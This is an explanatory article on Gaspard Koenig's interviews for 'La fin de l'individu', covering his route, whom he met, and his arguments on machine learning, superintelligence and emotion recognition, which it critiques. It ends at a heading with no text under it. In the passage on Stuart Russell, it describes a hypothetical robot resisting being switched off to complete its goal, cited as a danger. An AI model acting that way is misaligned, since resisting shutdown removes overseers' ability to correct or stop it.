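# Gaspard Koenig's interviews with AI researchers and entrepreneurs for "La fin de l'individu"

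## Why did Koenig travel the world to ask about AI, and how were the interviews done?

The French philosopher and essayist Gaspard Koenig travelled round the world to meet people who build, fund, study or regulate artificial intelligence, and spoke to 125 people in all. He wanted to know whether AI threatens free will, and whether the political order he believes in could survive if free will were lost. He recounts the journey in *La fin de l'individu* ("The end of the individual"), which Éditions de l'Observatoire published jointly with the news magazine *Le Point* on 11 September 2019.

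That order is classical liberalism, which bases rights, markets and votes on the view that individuals should choose for themselves and answer for their choices. Koenig (born 1982) studied philosophy at the École normale supérieure. According to the profile that opens the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), he then wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde, France's finance minister at the time, and advised the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. He also wrote columns for *Les Echos* and the *Financial Times*. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a classical liberal think tank whose *governance* page now lists the philosopher Monique Canto-Sperber as his successor as president.

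In a review of *La fin de l'individu* for *Philosophie Magazine*, Cédric Enjalbert (2019) notes that Koenig had barely returned from a tour of "the land of freedoms", the subject of a 2018 book, when he set off again. Koenig's German publisher says he has done several worldwide reporting projects with *Le Point*.

### Harari's challenge to liberals

A few terms recur throughout Koenig's questions. Free will is the capacity to make choices that are truly one's own. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. Utilitarianism is the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. Machine learning covers methods by which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For most of the book, Koenig uses "AI" to mean machine learning.

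In *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, Koenig later gave the sociologist Ivan Napreenko an example of how he thinks utilitarianism gets into software. Five people stand on the fifth rung of a ladder. Four of them can climb to the seventh rung if the other drops to the third. The average height rises from 5 to 6.2, so a utilitarian accepts the move, and the average hides the fifth person's loss. Koenig believes satellite navigation works the same way, suggesting routes that improve traffic overall but may slow a particular driver.

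Koenig set out on his travels because of a thesis in *Homo Deus*, a bestseller by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. He explains it in the introduction to *Das Ende des Individuums*, the German edition of his book. Individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal punishment all assume that people really choose. Scientists have been undermining that assumption in theory, and Harari predicts that industrial uses of AI will undermine it in practice. Algorithms would come to know people better than they know themselves and propose more rational decisions than they would reach alone, and people would go along because it is comfortable. Koenig asks why, after enough of this, anyone would need a vote or should accept criminal responsibility. Harari asks whether democracy, the free market and human rights can survive, and Koenig reads his answer as no.

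This argument is awkward for liberals, who usually defend markets by saying that nobody forced the customer. A nudge doesn't force anyone either, and if a recommendation algorithm produced the customer's wish, the fact that the customer got it proves rather little. Koenig suspects that some voluntary acts are not free. He asks what difference remains between Google and the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges for the same utilitarian ends. He also complains that liberals, worn out by centuries of quarrels with enemies of technology, refuse to look at the problem. The one notable exception he allows is the investor Peter Thiel, who likes to say that AI is communist because it centralises and standardises. Koenig wants liberals to revise their ideas as they did after the crash of 1929, when they gave up the more radical version of laissez-faire and conceded that states must regulate.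 He thinks AI should now make them question the primacy they give to individual rationality.

Koenig left home with a hypothesis he had taken from a historian, Harari, rather than from anyone who builds AI systems. He told Napreenko that the plot of the book formed easily because he began with Harari's ideas about the disappearance of free will, tried to rethink them, and then looked at what followed for public policy and technology. The trip ended with a conversation with Harari in Tel Aviv.

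### A journey on Tocqueville's model

Koenig travelled to test Harari's thesis, following the example of Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 and then wrote *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville believed democracy was coming in any case, and he went to America to see what it did to people, not because he wanted France to copy the Americans. Koenig takes a similar attitude to AI. Speaking to Napreenko, he quoted Tocqueville's wish to inspire "a saving fear", the sort that keeps people alert and fighting, and pointed out that Tocqueville never proposed going back to aristocracy. Koenig likewise has no wish to ban AI.

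Tocqueville's example also shaped the book's plan. He had traced the effects of democracy through one American institution after another. According to von Ungern Sternberg's review, *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu* (2021), Koenig does the same for AI in his fourth chapter, which moves from art and science to the economy, law and government.

The parallel with Tocqueville is loose in one respect. Tocqueville spent about nine months in a single country where democracy already existed, while Koenig went to at least six countries, and AI did not yet govern society in any of them in the way he feared. He named a counterpart to Tocqueville's America only in the later interview, saying "Today one must go to China". The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, doubted the comparison altogether and placed Koenig nearer to Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, the journalist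 who founded *L'Express* and whose *Le Défi américain* warned Europeans in 1967 that American companies were overtaking them. The reviewer added that this was no small compliment.

Koenig also travelled because, in his view, AI has no capital. During earlier upheavals, he argues, thinkers could live in the city where the change was happening, as Spinoza did in Amsterdam, Adam Smith in Edinburgh and Marx in London. AI specialists are scattered across several continents, and in Silicon Valley he found little interest in the humanities. By visiting the specialists one after another, he hoped to piece together a "virtual" world city where philosophy and engineering would meet again.

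### The route and its date

Koenig travelled westward, and in his introduction he lists twelve cities: Cambridge, Oxford, Boston, New York, Washington, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv, Copenhagen and Paris. He averaged about ten interviews per city over what he calls several months, including four weeks on the American West Coast. He interviewed researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, professors, legislators, artists and a stage magician in Los Angeles. He wanted to meet them where they lived and worked, and mostly did, but he had to interview the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan over Skype.

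The dates of Koenig's journey are unclear, but the American part almost certainly took place before 2019. Napreenko, whose interview the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog published on 9 October 2023, dates the journey to 2019. However, Koenig twice mentions that it was summer while he was in California. If that was the summer of 2019, he would have had to finish there, visit China, Israel and Denmark, write 400 pages and get them printed before 20 August, the date of Enjalbert's review.

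The summer of 2018 fits much better than ForkLog's date, which probably comes from the year of publication. Koenig discusses a headline from early that summer about an AI that had beaten fifteen Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. He also visited an exhibition on the cult of the machine at the De Young Museum in San Francisco, which ran from March to August 2018. One of his footnotes cites an essay dated 13 March 2019, so he was still working on the text that spring. He most likely visited America in the summer of 2018 and made the later stops in the following months. The difference of a year matters a little, because it puts the American conversations before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and more than four years before ChatGPT.

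The book does not follow the order of the trip. Koenig writes that the journey began in Facebook's European AI laboratories, which Enjalbert places in Paris, but his list of cities starts with Cambridge, and a few pages later he writes that his wanderings began in New York. The first chapter opens in a start-up's conference room in Tel Aviv, jumps to the magician's workshop in Los Angeles and then goes back to New York. He describes the talk with Harari in Tel Aviv as the end of the journey, although Copenhagen and Paris come after Tel Aviv in the list. Enjalbert also mentions Berlin, which is not on the list. Because Koenig arranges his scenes by theme, readers cannot work out from the sequence of chapters which conversation changed his mind about what.

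### Getting through the door

The introduction opens with the reply Koenig received when he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky for an interview: "Sorry, I can't help you." Yudkowsky is an American researcher who has argued since the 2000s that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could wipe out humanity. Koenig jokes that Gmail may have written the reply, then treats it as a sign of the gulf between the masters of technology and the public, and of an industry that regards philosophical scruples as a luxury. A five-word reply is weak evidence for such broad conclusions. Yudkowsky is also an odd example of an engineer with no time for philosophy, since he works at a non-profit institute and has published at length on rationality, ethics and decision theory.

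Koenig also found that strangers in Silicon Valley never replied to a cheerful email ("Hi Mark! I am a French philosopher"). He got almost all his appointments through introductions, and asking for one took skill and followed an etiquette that he compares to that of Versailles. He told Napreenko that a visitor to Google had to get through "labyrinths of approvals", and he found the culture of secrecy there disconcerting in a company that decides what people find when they search. Siddharth Suri, a Microsoft computer scientist who had studied Amazon's online pieceworkers for years, had likewise never managed to speak to the people in charge at Amazon.

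Koenig often reached a city with his diary half empty and filled it as he met people. The meetings could be short. He told Napreenko that people gave him "the minimum time", and he thought them closed in their own views. He doesn't mention a fixed list of questions for everyone in his introduction. He went through his New York appointments on painkillers, turning his better ear to whoever was speaking, because he had caught an infection in both ears while swimming near Boston.

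Koenig was also learning the subject as he went. A few days after the visit to Facebook's laboratory, the computer scientist Aurélie Jean introduced him to the programming language Python while they were travelling together on a TGV, the French high-speed train. He was struck that she typed instructions directly to the computer in a plain black window instead of clicking on icons. He compared ordinary users like himself to children who need slices of cake to do sums. He admits that he did not get through even the introduction of the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An IBM researcher at a whiteboard in New York finally sorted out the vocabulary for him. He claims no more than a *teinture*, Montaigne's word for a light colouring of knowledge.

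Koenig learned about machine learning from the people he had come to question, which is disarming but also a constraint. If one of them gave him a partial picture of what the technology could do, he had little to check it against except the other interviews.

### Who was in the sample, and who was missing

The access Koenig did get was unusually good. He talked to Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and visited Stuart Russell at home in Berkeley. According to Enjalbert, he also talked to the mathematician Cédric Villani and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. The opening chapter gives the real names and workplaces of most of the people in it, and the book ends with a directory of interviewees, so a sceptical reader has names to follow up. Von Ungern Sternberg disagrees with parts of the argument but still calls the book the most stimulating she has read on the subject.

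The reviewer at Le Quotidien du Médecin described Koenig as a journalist with an enviable address book who had met nearly everyone who counted in the places where people were inventing AI, but was less sure that "philosopher" was the right word. Koenig seems not to mind being called a journalist. When he described his working method to Napreenko, he spoke of the pluses and minuses "of being a journalist". Finding interviewees through contacts does affect who gets interviewed, though. Someone who has worked for a finance minister and a development bank can find an acquaintance to write the necessary email, but will tend to reach the people such acquaintances know. Founders, professors and heads of laboratories are much easier to reach this way than a junior engineer with doubts about the product.

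Yudkowsky's absence leaves a gap, because he is the person best known for arguing that AI will destroy humanity, and Koenig firmly disagrees. Koenig's second chapter is titled "The myth of superintelligence". According to SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), a summary published before a lecture in Paris, he thinks AI calls for caution because it wears away critical judgement, not because it will destroy us. Russell partly fills the gap, since he also warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, but his version of the worry is milder than Yudkowsky's.

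The thin coverage of China is the more surprising weakness. Five of the twelve cities on the route are American and only two are Chinese, although Koenig himself says one has to go to China to see a society that AI governs. Even Xiaowei Ding, whose medical imaging company has offices in Shanghai and Los Angeles, met him on a campus in Los Angeles. When Napreenko asked whether he regretted not interviewing more Chinese people, Koenig did not really answer. He said that it was easy to be charmed by them, that their confidence was contagious, and that he had seen Europeans in China start to criticise Europe's approach to regulation. That may call for caution with Chinese interviewees, but it hardly justifies having fewer of them.

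The interviews have another imbalance, which none of the reviewers mentions. Koenig opens the book with the divide between people who write the code and people who are subject to it, and his worry about free will concerns the second group. Yet his 125 specialists come overwhelmingly from the first group, or from the professions that study and regulate it. He meets users by chance, such as the Uber driver on the way to Russell's house who was taking programming classes in the belief that AI was the future.

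Koenig would probably reply that he left room for chance on purpose. He writes that reportage means accepting some luck and some ignorance, and he cheerfully admits to the aimlessness of his half-empty diary, which he suspects AI would eliminate. His way of travelling also fits the book's later defence of a "right to wander". But much of his luck came through introductions. Social scientists call this snowball sampling, where each contact leads to the next. It helps an interviewer get into a closed world but reveals little about what people outside that circle think.

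## What did researchers tell Koenig about how AI works and how far it can go?

In the first chapter of *Das Ende des Individuums*, Koenig argues that AI is an illusion. He takes the word from John Gaughan, the stage magician he visited in Los Angeles, and then quotes several computer scientists to explain the illusion. Gaughan owns a replica of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton. Amazon named Amazon Mechanical Turk after it, a website where companies and researchers pay people for small online tasks, and Koenig took the name as a clue to how AI works.

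The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built the original Mechanical Turk in 1769. A figure in a turban sat behind a cabinet, moved the chess pieces jerkily, rolled its eyes and defeated opponents including Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Before each show the exhibitor opened the cabinet to show the audience the gears, while mirrors and false bottoms hid a human chess player. The Turk impressed people for most of a century and burned in Philadelphia in 1854.

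Gaughan began his reconstruction of the Turk about forty years before Koenig's visit, using descriptions he found in libraries in Berlin, Paris and London. He let Koenig touch the figure and open the flaps but wouldn't reveal how anyone fitted inside. He told Koenig he was still amazed by how primitive the human mind is. Children are harder to fool because they have not yet learned the social cues that make adults look where the magician points. He said of AI, "It is an illusion. It belongs to my world." He thought the illusion was useful, because the Turk had helped spur the industrial revolution.

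Gaughan is an expert on audiences rather than software, and his remark works better as advice to audiences than as an account of machines. The Turk needed its player for every move, whereas an AI system can run without the people who helped make it, though there may be thousands of them. Koenig overlooks this difference throughout the chapter.

### A lesson at IBM

"Francesca", an IBM researcher and computer scientist from the University of Padua, clarified the vocabulary for Koenig. He doesn't give her surname, but she is almost certainly Francesca Rossi, who taught at Padua before she joined IBM and took charge of its work on AI ethics.

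Francesca explained that from the 1950s, AI mostly meant following logical rules that people had written. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran through millions of possible combinations in seconds. Researchers now call this rule-based approach "good old-fashioned AI", and it suits closed systems such as a chessboard. Around 2000, programs began to learn for themselves. The internet had produced huge amounts of data, computers had become far more powerful, and researchers had gone back to neural networks, in which many small processing units connect to one another, a little like neurons in a brain.

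Koenig explains the difference using the example of a cat. A programmer who wants a computer to find cats in photographs by written rules must first define a cat. If the definition includes four paws, the programmer must also define a paw, perhaps as a roughly rectangular shape of one colour that ends in a star, and decide how far apart the four rectangles may be. The rule still fails for a cat that has lost a leg, though a two-year-old would recognise it as a cat at once.

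In machine learning, the program learns from examples instead of definitions. People sort a huge number of pictures into those with cats and those without. The program goes through them and adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it has picked up patterns that go with the label "cat". It can then estimate the probability that a new picture contains a cat. The weights don't translate into rules that a person could read, so nobody can explain in detail how the program got its answer. The method also needs an enormous number of examples. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li supplied them with ImageNet, a database of millions of images. Her team recruited tens of thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort the images into more than 20,000 categories.

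Francesca summed up by saying that AI produces no general concepts. Koenig, who hears Plato in this, writes that a human mind can recognise all cats after seeing one, while an AI has to see all the others before it can recognise one. Alexandre Lebrun, a French machine-learning specialist who was surprised by his own mind but not by his AI, admitted to him that nobody can easily explain how people generalise from so few examples.

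Koenig thinks an experiment by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an engineer at Google, confirms the point. Agüera y Arcas had a program reduce its millions of cat pictures to a single image of "cat". It produced a jumble, with chaotic whiskers on top of something that might have been a tail. Koenig concludes that the machine's methods are still clumsy compared with human concepts. But any picture shows a cat of a particular colour in a particular position, so no single picture could show the general idea of a cat. George Berkeley made the same argument about triangles in 1710. One should therefore expect a jumble whether or not the program has a concept of a cat.

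Koenig also leaves part of his notes out of his argument. He lists three ways a machine can learn: from labelled examples, from rewards for good results (reinforcement learning), and from data without labels. But he builds the chapter on the example of the cat, which illustrates only learning from labels. The strongest chess program of the day had learned from rewards. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess, played against itself and overtook the best existing program within hours. It had no human games to study, so its play did not rely on hidden human work.

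### The people behind the labels

Siddharth Suri of Microsoft described Amazon's hidden workers to Koenig. Koenig mentions housewives in India, disabled people in Europe and unemployed people in the United States, who label pictures, analyse vibrations or solve mathematical problems for an average of about two dollars an hour. Suri estimated that about half the workforce turns over every six months. This labour is also called ghost work, and Koenig credits Suri with the name "ghost workers".

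Koenig sees some good in this work because anyone with an internet connection can get it, and he thinks people who count the jobs AI destroys tend to forget these jobs. But he objects that the workers can't bargain and that their pay is unrelated to the value they create. He hopes forums such as Turkopticon, where workers rate the people who hire them, will grow into international trade unions.

Suri also described what he calls the paradox of automation's last mile. Whenever engineers automate one task, another appears that needs people, so the little jobs change but don't become fewer. Connected household devices, for example, will need a lot of human help to configure and train. Koenig infers from this that AI is the optimised combination of millions of human intelligences.

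The inference goes further than Suri's evidence. The last mile can keep moving only if machines keep taking over tasks that people used to do. The paradox therefore implies that some human work will remain at any given moment, but it sets no limit on what machines will eventually do. Its prediction about work has held up well. AI companies still pay people to write and grade answers, now including doctors, lawyers and mathematicians.

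Koenig applies the same reasoning to the headline about the AI that beat fifteen Chinese doctors. He would have written that thousands of doctors had pooled their expertise by labelling tens of thousands of images of tumours. He asks what is miraculous about ten thousand doctors doing better than fifteen.

He found support in Xiaowei Ding, the founder of VoxelCloud, a medical imaging company that had raised nearly 30 million dollars in two years. Doctors send VoxelCloud a scan and a description of the symptoms, and the software suggests a possible diagnosis and treatments. How closely a person supervises it depends on the difficulty of the case. VoxelCloud pays American and Chinese doctors to label the scans it learns from. Ding found the Chinese doctors faster, cheaper and more open to the technology, but said their labels were of lower quality. He told Koenig that the software does "the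 dirty work" of connecting symptoms with images and does not deal with medical causes. He dismissed contests between robots and doctors as publicity.

Ding was describing his own product, but other medical systems learn from something better than doctors' opinions. Le Temps' *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT* (2023) describes a program, trained on patients diagnosed by a test, that looks for Covid in lung X-rays. Such a program can pick up signs that no radiologist has noticed, in which case the comparison to ten thousand doctors outvoting fifteen no longer applies.

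A large trial has since tested the kind of partnership Ding had in mind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) followed about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial, cited by the medical news site ecancer in January 2026, showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. So Ding was right that AI could do the dirty work. The trial didn't test AI on its own, so it can't show whether hospitals will still need radiologists.

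### The same result by another route

Yann LeCun of Facebook made Gaughan's point more precisely, telling Koenig that AI reproduces results, not processes. He said "neural network" is a metaphor, just as an aeroplane's wing is a metaphor for a bird's. In the 1890s the French engineer Clément Ader modelled a flying machine on a bat, and according to Koenig it never left the ground. A computer likewise can't copy a brain with 80 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections, so it can only reach the same answer, such as "cat", by other means.

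Jerry Kaplan agreed that a program simulates thinking without duplicating what happens in a human mind. He has little patience with people who expect a "singularity", the moment when AI escapes human control by improving itself. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a computer. Kaplan reads the test as a game of imitation. Turing's 1950 version begins with a man pretending to be a woman, and Kaplan compares it to the police interrogations in which gay men in England had to pass as straight. Turing himself was gay. On this reading, a computer that wins has shown only that it can deceive.

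Koenig also cites Plato's *Sophist*, where the sophist deals in copies that pass for the real thing. He thinks we have a right to know whether a person or a computer was in the other room, even if the computer passes the test. That is a good principle for conversations, but it has little bearing on what a computer can do. A simulated storm leaves nobody wet, as the philosopher John Searle liked to point out, but a simulated addition gives a real sum. Koenig's argument depends on intelligence being more like the storm, and the kinds of intelligence that people pay for, such as finding tumours, look more like the addition.

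LeCun's comparison actually suggests that machines could surpass people without working the way people do, just as aeroplanes fly higher and faster than any bird without flapping their wings. Since speaking to Koenig, he has often said that machines will one day surpass people in every field. The difference in process he described to Koenig was about engineering, and he never took it as a limit on what machines could do.

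### Superintelligence as a myth

Koenig's second chapter calls superintelligence a myth, an argument that depends on AI having a limit. The publisher's German sample ends before that chapter, so this outline of his case is based on the chapter's three headings and his later comments.

One heading is "No superintelligence without a superorganism". Koenig explained the idea in a newspaper column, apparently for *Les Echos*, in the spring of 2023. He relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who links thought to homeostasis, a body's process of keeping conditions such as temperature and chemistry within the limits of survival. Koenig argues that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they are flesh and blood. He says a superintelligence would have no purposes of its own, and so could "want" neither good nor evil.

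Another heading reverses Descartes's joke, at the start of his *Discourse on Method*, that good sense is the best distributed thing in the world. For robots, Koenig writes, it is the worst distributed. The remaining heading is "Polanyi's paradox", the economist David Autor's name for Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face or riding a bicycle, so nobody can program a computer to follow them. But with Francesca's cat, the computer had already got around this obstacle by learning from examples what a cat is.

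Stuart Russell was well placed to answer the argument from the body, but Koenig's first chapter describes only the ride to his house, not what Russell told him. The chapter includes no conversation from Oxford either. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published a month after Koenig's, is mainly concerned with the danger of a capable machine pursuing a badly chosen objective, even if it has no desires. Russell argues that a robot given the objective of fetching coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. According to Air Mail, an online magazine, Russell has called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s.

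His remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives and to leave them uncertain about what people want, so that they have reason to ask and to accept correction. *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris Metro listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* before a choir rehearsal. He has hardly softened his position since. In a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It's time to get rid of the CEO"), he wanted companies to prove that an AI with general human abilities would be safe before anyone builds one. He granted that "safe" is much easier to define for an aeroplane than for such an AI.

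The two men disagree about whether a machine needs to want anything to be dangerous, and Koenig's column doesn't address Russell's reason for thinking that it needn't. Koenig assumes there that people fear an AI with some form of consciousness. Yet Vallotton (2025), in *Superintelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence department, defines superintelligence purely by ability and leaves open what such a machine would feel. A sceptical analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) is more careful than Koenig's headings, where "unproven" would have been a safer word than "myth". It argues that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that forecasts of it rest on assumptions, such as that more data and computing power will keep bringing progress.

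Koenig also misjudged who held the opposing view. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That autumn Koenig told Napreenko that relatively few AI experts had signed. He said that the signatories were mostly astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists, and that people who don't really understand the technology often hold such ideas.

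Koenig's own column, half a year earlier, had begun by naming Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Harari among the letter's signatories. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell co-wrote the textbook whose introduction Koenig found too difficult. John Hopfield, who invented an important early neural network, also signed. Specialists may well have been a minority among the tens of thousands of signatories, and LeCun publicly refused to sign. But ignorance of how AI works can't explain why Bengio and Russell did. In the column, Koenig also mistakenly calls Nick Bostrom, one of the theorists behind the letter, an astrophysicist, while UnHerd (2023) correctly introduces him as a philosopher.

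The oddest part of the quarrel is that Koenig shared one of the letter's main concerns, which was whether we should let machines flood our information channels with untruth. He had come to fear this most.

### From the cat to the proof

Koenig's fear came partly from a quotation about compost. He told Napreenko that he was writing about philosophers and the earth and could find nothing philosophical about compost. ChatGPT gave him a splendid passage from the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*, but he read the whole volume and the passage wasn't there. When he complained, ChatGPT apologised. Koenig thought it did so because "pardon" was the most likely word to follow a complaint, not because it had gone back to check Rousseau. He calls ChatGPT the "anti-Wikipedia" because it offers knowledge without sources.

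He was right about the ChatGPT of that year. In Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023), François Fleuret, who heads the machine-learning group at the University of Geneva, likened ChatGPT to a child who had learned nothing at school except how to express itself. ChatGPT could not yet look up facts. Fleuret was also struck by abilities that went far beyond anything people had taught it, which Koenig doesn't mention.

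Koenig's general view had barely changed since 2019. He told Napreenko that machines don't think and that "intelligence" is as much a metaphor as "neural network". La Vie des idées, a French online review, later published a similar complaint about words like "learning" and "agency" (2025). Koenig said a program needs millions of examples to learn to recognise a cat, while a child needs one. But he conceded that the program ends up recognising cats better than a person does, which means that a different process need not produce a limited result.

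Training methods had changed a good deal. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which people wrote but nobody has to label. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Developers then added reinforcement learning on problems where a computer can check the answer, which resembles AlphaZero's self-play more than Francesca's cat example. Even the claim about concepts looks less secure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) found a pattern of activity inside one of Anthropic's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Whether that pattern is a concept is debatable, but it connects different representations of the same thing, as a concept does.

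Doan (2026), in *Et l'IA créa*, takes up the French version of Koenig's claim, that AI is only frozen knowledge. Doan accepts that the models learn from existing data but doubts that this limits them to frozen knowledge. Mathematics now provides the clearest test. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). A month later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Nobody could have labelled these answers in advance, because nobody knew them. The models drew on a great deal of human mathematics, as every mathematician does.

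Koenig also complained in his column that nobody can demonstrate, refute or explain what ChatGPT produces. Yet he had refuted the Rousseau quotation himself by reading Rousseau, and the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader can therefore know that the result is true without knowing how the model found it. Answers to most questions can't be checked this way, so Koenig's worry about sources still applies to them.

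Lebrun's comparison with the child also holds in one respect. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the trillions of words a language model is trained on before it writes well. His question of how people learn so much from so little is still unanswered.

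## What did Koenig find in Silicon Valley, China, Israel and Europe?

Koenig asked people how AI worked and watched how they lived and what they took for granted. His fifth chapter uses a philosophy or a religion to explain how each of three regions treats AI. He argues that China embraces it because of Confucius, Europe resists it in the spirit of the Stoics, and the United States, with its Protestant morality, is somewhere in between.

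### Lunch at Sand Hill

In California, an investor whom Koenig doesn't name took him to lunch at Madera, the restaurant of the Rosewood Sand Hill hotel near Stanford. Satellite navigation couldn't find it. "That's deliberate," the investor said. "It's a world of insiders." The small houses nearby belonged to venture capital funds such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, which had tens of billions of dollars to spend. Founders went from door to door asking for money. Koenig could spot them because they wore jackets, talked fast and smiled too much, while the investors wore neon trainers.

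The host, an anonymous investor, told Koenig that neither founders nor investors had the slightest idea of the social and political consequences of their technologies. That is a striking admission from an insider, but it is also one investor's opinion of the competition. Koenig concludes that Sand Hill needs more Pascal. Pascal, a seventeenth-century philosopher and entrepreneur, distinguished the respect owed to rank from the esteem owed to merit, and Koenig suspects the masters of Silicon Valley of confusing the two.

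In four weeks on the West Coast, Koenig entered only one office with shelves full of classics, that of Peter Thiel's foundation in Los Angeles. It had the memoirs of Saint-Simon, the works of the French thinker René Girard and, in the waiting room, Pascal's discourses on the condition of the great. Koenig describes the books but no meeting with Thiel. He introduces the line "AI is communist" as something Thiel likes to repeat, but Thiel had already used it in public at Stanford in January 2018, so Koenig needn't have heard it from him. Thiel is an odd ally because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

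Engineers elsewhere did read philosophy. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Koenig found the AI researcher Leslie Kaelbling surrounded by analytic philosophy and enthusiastic about the American logician Willard Quine. He has little taste for that tradition, and grumbled to Napreenko that he had met it everywhere. So his complaint that the industry doesn't think is partly about which philosophers its engineers read. He suggests that Europeans distrust AI partly because they reject analytic philosophy, although two of the AI forerunners he lists, Hilbert and Frege, were German.

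Napreenko also asked about a recurring figure in the book, the start-up founder who forbids his own children to use what he makes. Koenig called this "pure hypocrisy" and cited Steve Jobs, who kept the iPad from his children. He said such people know the problems all too well and make their own children read and exercise, while working-class children have smartphones from the age of two.

This doesn't fit well with the lunch at Sand Hill, where founders had no idea what they were doing. Perhaps they notice how an app affects a ten-year-old at the dinner table but think less about how it affects an election. Banning the apps at home isn't hypocritical unless they sell them to other people's children.

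Koenig also drew conclusions about the American public, but on weaker evidence. At the De Young Museum in San Francisco, visitors could choose three words out of about thirty to describe technology. They favoured words like "creativity" and "progress" and ignored "surveillance" and "alienation". He took this as a sign that most Americans don't share the worries expressed in the books on display at City Lights, an independent bookshop in the city. But visitors to one San Francisco museum are hardly representative of the country. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited.

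### The voice that gives its owner away

The first chapter begins in Tel Aviv with Koenig saying "That's magic." At a start-up there, Yuval Mor showed him a program that used a speaker's voice to display their feelings in real time, including frustration, loneliness and hidden desire. Koenig calls Mor the founder. *Study*, a Fierce Biotech news report on the company's medical research, identifies him as chief executive of Beyond Verbal, which describes its business as "emotions analytics".

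Koenig mentions no attempt to check the results, and it is hard to see how he could have checked them. According to Speech Technology's *The 2017 Speech Industry Star Performers*, the software tracked 430 emotions. Mor said it was based on 2.5 million recordings in more than 40 languages, each tagged by emotion. But the tags record how a voice sounded to someone else, so software trained on them may not learn what the speaker feels. A good actor could probably fool both the software and a listener. The demonstration showed that the program could quickly put plausible labels on speech, which may be enough to sell it to telemarketers, another use Koenig mentions.

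The company also worked with the Mayo Clinic on a study that linked features of the voice to coronary artery disease, a build-up of plaque in the heart's arteries. Koenig describes the link as one with heart failure instead. Fierce Biotech reports that the study was double-blind and involved 120 patients. Borfitz (2022) explains that six features of the voice were associated with the disease, and that the researchers later combined many more features into a single score. IET's *Coronary artery disease and more predicted by voice recording analysis* reports that people with high scores in a follow-up study were 2.6 times as likely to suffer major heart problems, but that the method was not ready for clinics. The researchers had used software trained on voices from Israel. In the American College of Cardiology's *Speaking from the Heart* (2022), Jaskanwal Sara, who presented the results, called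 for tests in other languages and more diverse populations.

So the claim about arteries has better evidence behind it, even though it sounds more like magic. Doctors can examine an artery to check whether the software was right, but no scan detects hidden desire. European lawmakers had similar doubts about the science of emotion recognition. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, though a call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions. Koenig was not entirely convinced either, and a few pages later he wonders whether emotion recognition will one day look as crude as the Mechanical Turk.

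### A laboratory in Paris and two missing cities

At Facebook's laboratory in Paris, Koenig watched a young researcher absorbed in thousands of lines of code on half a dozen screens. She was trying to predict what would happen next in a picture of a street, whether a car would move off, a pedestrian cross or a child drop a ball. Koenig instinctively stepped back, perhaps afraid that a line describing his own behaviour would appear. What he had seen gave little reason for such a fear, since drivers make the same guesses about pedestrians all day and nobody thinks this deprives pedestrians of free will.

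The laboratory was in Europe but belonged to an American company, which fits the bleak view of the continent that reviewers found in the book. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vive l'arbitre libre* calls Europe a political and technological dwarf, and presents this as all the more reason to invent a model in which individuals keep their rights.

Koenig's other European visits are harder to trace. His list of stops and the publisher's description of the book both include Copenhagen, but neither describes a scene or names anyone there. Enjalbert says he went on to Berlin after Paris, but doesn't mention whom he met there.

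### Confidence in China

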